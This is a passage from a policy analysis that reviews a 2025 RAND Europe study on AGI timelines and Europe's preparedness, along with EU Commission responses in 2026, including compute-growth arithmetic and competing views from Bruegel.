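CFG's most careful work on when AGI might arrive is *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND Europe published in December 2025. Daan Juijn and Max Reddel, who co-wrote the CERN plan, were among the report's eleven authors. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025, stopping when new ones added little. They give a window of 2030 to 2040, or earlier, for AI that matches people at most, but not all, cognitive work.

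Negele and colleagues began with company leaders, who had mostly suggested that AGI was two to five years away. They noted the leaders' incentives and early access to new models, and thought the leaders' past forecasts had been comparatively accurate. They cited a review by the researcher Benjamin Todd, who thought the leaders were probably too optimistic by several years, but not by decades. Adding five years to the leaders' estimates gives roughly 2032 to 2035, well inside the window.

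Unlike the Commission, Negele and colleagues did not stop there. They set the leaders' estimates beside several others:

| Source | Date of the evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2024–2025 | Within 2 to 5 years |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 25% chance by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Late 2024 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
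| Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters | By 2023 | About 25% by the late 2020s |
| Expert judgements, combined by the research group Epoch AI | 2023 | 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 |
| Mathematical models, combined by Epoch AI | 2023 | 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 |

Negele and colleagues also mentioned a 2022 survey of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, who gave much later dates. Nearly all the numbers were one to three years old when the study came out. Most predate the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in late 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Negele and colleagues pointed out some of these dates. Since forecasters had been moving their estimates earlier, newer figures would probably have favoured an earlier window.

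The sources also forecast different things. Metaculus requires an AGI to handle robotics, which the study's own definition does not. Epoch AI combined forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Both are harder tests than matching people at most cognitive work, so AI would probably pass them later.

Negele and colleagues found Epoch AI's combined judgements broadly consistent with Todd's review. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sources used forecasts from Metaculus and Samotsvety and would tend to agree even if those forecasts were wrong.

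If the chance of AGI rises evenly between the dates in the table, Epoch AI's combined judgements also make it less likely to arrive between 2030 and 2040 (16%) than before 2030 (25%), with a 59% chance that it arrives after 2040 or never. A minister who reads "2030 to 2040" will probably assume that AGI is most likely to arrive then. Negele and colleagues claimed only that arrival in those years was plausible enough to deserve attention, and their evidence supports that.

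### The growth figure and the search for obstacles

Negele and colleagues then asked whether AI could keep improving fast enough. They reported that "effective compute" grows about 15-fold a year. This measure combines how much compute developers use with how efficiently they use it.

The compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Better methods also halve the compute needed for the same result every eight months, so efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, each year. The combined yearly growth is 5 × 2.83, or about 14-fold. In the executive summary, Negele and colleagues rounded the efficiency gain to 3, which may explain the figure of 15.

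The rounding makes little difference in a single year, but over five years it makes the total a third too large, about 760,000-fold instead of 570,000-fold. A slowdown would change the total far more. If compute grew 2.5-fold and efficiency doubled each year, effective compute would grow fivefold a year, or about 3,000-fold over five years.

To see whether such a slowdown was likely, they looked for obstacles in data, compute and algorithms.

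By late 2024 developers had used most of the good text on the internet. They responded by having models attempt problems many times, checking the answers automatically and training the models on the attempts that worked. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A model trained to fill in American tax returns might do badly with Belgian ones.

Electricity looked like the tightest limit on the growth of AI training compute. One projection had the world's AI data centres needing 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Growth might also slow if investors lost patience. Negele and colleagues thought it might slow somewhat, but cited experts who expected that, before 2030, training runs would be 1,000 times larger than the largest at the time. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes about 4.3 years, so those experts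 expected almost no slowdown.

Good ideas for improving algorithms may become harder to find, but AI may also help find them. One theoretical study estimated a 40% chance that automated research could fit three years of progress into four months.

Negele and colleagues found no obstacle that would clearly stop progress before AGI. This shows that developers can probably continue their current approach, but not that the approach will lead to AGI. In the survey that Salvaggio cites, most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. Negele and colleagues acknowledged this objection and noted that AGI might need several fundamental advances.

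At least one of the Centre's projections already looks too slow. It expected models to succeed at about half of month-long software tasks by 2031, but the figures in the British government's 2026 scenarios imply that models would reach that level in spring 2028 at the same rate of progress.

### How prepared Europe is

The study then examines how well Europe would cope if AGI arrived soon. Negele and colleagues judge European governments on how well they understand frontier AI, what they control in the industry and whether their plans fit together.

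The think tanks found that the British government understood AGI best. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million and could pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million but, unlike the British institute, has legal powers over companies. France had assembled an institute from existing bodies, and Germany had no equivalent. By 2026 the AI Office had more staff than the British institute, but most of them worked outside its safety team.

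Europe's position in the industry was worse. Its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders, and it had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States. European start-ups attracted 6% of the world's venture capital for AI. Mistral expected revenue of $60 million in 2025, when OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year.

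Last year's model is good enough for most offices, but Negele and colleagues worried that the lag of 6 to 12 months would widen once leading companies used AI to build their next models. Europe would also depend on foreigners for the best systems. The American order in June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models exposed the kind of dependence they had described.

Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and few AI companies would want to lose the European market. But using either as a threat could provoke retaliation, and member states often disagree about how far to go. The study also found that the EU's AI programmes were scattered across departments, with limited coordination.

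### A report before a plan

After this diagnosis, Negele and colleagues asked von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" rather than giving her a list of policies. It would cover how Europe could gain economically without becoming too dependent, how its societies could adapt to rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. They wanted the report within six months.

Negele and colleagues modelled their proposed report on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi had a mandate from von der Leyen, a small team of experts and enough standing to say unpopular things. They wanted a lead author who also had technical credibility and could pay specialists several times normal EU salaries. The author would present the results to the EU's national leaders at a dedicated event.

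The Centre gave three reasons for commissioning another report first. Mistakes could be very expensive, and Europe might not have time to correct them. AGI would affect defence, taxes, jobs and diplomacy together, so separate plans might conflict. The right policy could also depend on technical details. For example, a government might spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres designed for a training method that developers then abandon.

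This was a change for CFG, which in 2024 had been sure that Europe should build an institution that could produce frontier models. The 2025 study's questions for the new report include whether Europe needs to build such models and whether it can.

Draghi's example is only partly encouraging. Negele and colleagues acknowledged that, a year after he published his report, the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations (11%), but they argued that he had still changed how officials discussed competitiveness. The report also took him about a year, and they allowed half that time for a subject on which experts disagree much more.

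A six-month delay is short if AGI arrives in 2035, but long if it arrives as soon as the most optimistic executives expect. The delay would do little harm if governments took the obvious steps in the meantime. Negele and colleagues themselves wrote that improving governments' understanding of AI was mainly a matter of political will. The Commission could, for example, hire more specialists for the AI Office without waiting for a report to recommend it.

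### The speech as evidence

Negele and colleagues opened their study by citing von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning as a sign that opinion was changing, although the Commission had by then named three AI executives among its sources for it. The executives' expectations therefore appear twice in the study, once as company forecasts and once, without being attributed to them, as the view of a European leader.

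The circularity can make the subject seem more urgent, because a reader may conclude that politicians and industry reached the same view separately, when von der Leyen had largely taken hers from industry. The problem would grow if the Commission then cited the study to justify its own expectations. A clause giving the source of von der Leyen's claim would have prevented this. The 2030–2040 window is not affected, because her speech is not one of the forecasts behind it.

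### Prospering below the frontier

Bruegel, a Brussels institute for economic policy, starts from different assumptions. In a 2024 policy brief, its researcher Bertin Martens asked whether the EU should try to catch up with the United States or "prosper below the tech frontier". He doubted that subsidised computing would solve the problem, because too few European companies could earn back the cost of frontier models. He saw more promise in specialised applications built on models from elsewhere. Martens treats AI as an important technology that Europe can buy, and his argument does not depend on a date for AGI.

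Both positions depend on what would happen if Europe could no longer buy the best American models. Suppose that losing them for a year would cost the EU €200 billion, a little over 1% of its GDP, and that a European laboratory's slightly older models would prevent half the damage. (Both figures are invented.) A €32.5 billion laboratory would then be worth building as insurance alone if the chance of losing access were above about one in three. If AI had become so important that the loss would be €1 trillion, a 6.5% chance would be enough.

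People who expect AGI by 2035 will tend to choose the larger figure and want the laboratory, while those who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier office technology, will choose the smaller figure and spend the money on helping companies use AI. The American suspension in June 2026 makes a cut-off easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how much a long one would cost.

### What the Commission did in 2026

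Von der Leyen moved closer to Bruegel's position in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, when she said that Europe need not develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. It also differs greatly from her 2024 proposal for a CERN-like institution.

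Von der Leyen took the dangers of frontier AI more seriously than before. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) says she would bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Amodei had used those words in the title of his essay that month, so an executive's language had again reached the Commission president without going through a think tank. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries.

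That cooperation would cover testing models and warning early of dangers, which fits CFG's call for governments to understand AI better, a call many others had also made. The speech's list of AI initiatives did not include an AGI preparedness report.

The Commission's other plans mostly concerned existing AI. In July it presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) discussed the plan in the context of Europe's reliance on American suppliers. In September the Commission promised initiatives that member states could join in health, transport, food, manufacturing, and defence and space.

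On 30 November von der Leyen received a report from her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens. The report resembled Draghi's in form. HuffPost Greece (2026) describes ten measures to be carried out by 2030, six priority sectors, and proposals to reform taxes and the welfare state. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) adds that Snabe wanted simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.

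Snabe's deadline for Europe to catch up falls between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. It concerns when Europe must act, not when AGI will arrive, and it is hard to test without an agreed measure of catching up. CFG set a similarly urgent deadline in 2024, and most of the same options were still available two years later.

In November, the Commission also received advice from its ethics group on governing AI for safety, security and human agency, in *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). A group of outside experts had meanwhile written *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which is closer to what Negele and colleagues wanted. It covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and stronger public institutions. The group worked from May to September, which suggests that six months was a realistic timetable. Industry experts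 could comment but had no vote or veto. But no EU institution commissioned the strategy, so it lacks the political mandate that Negele and colleagues considered essential, and no official has to respond to it.
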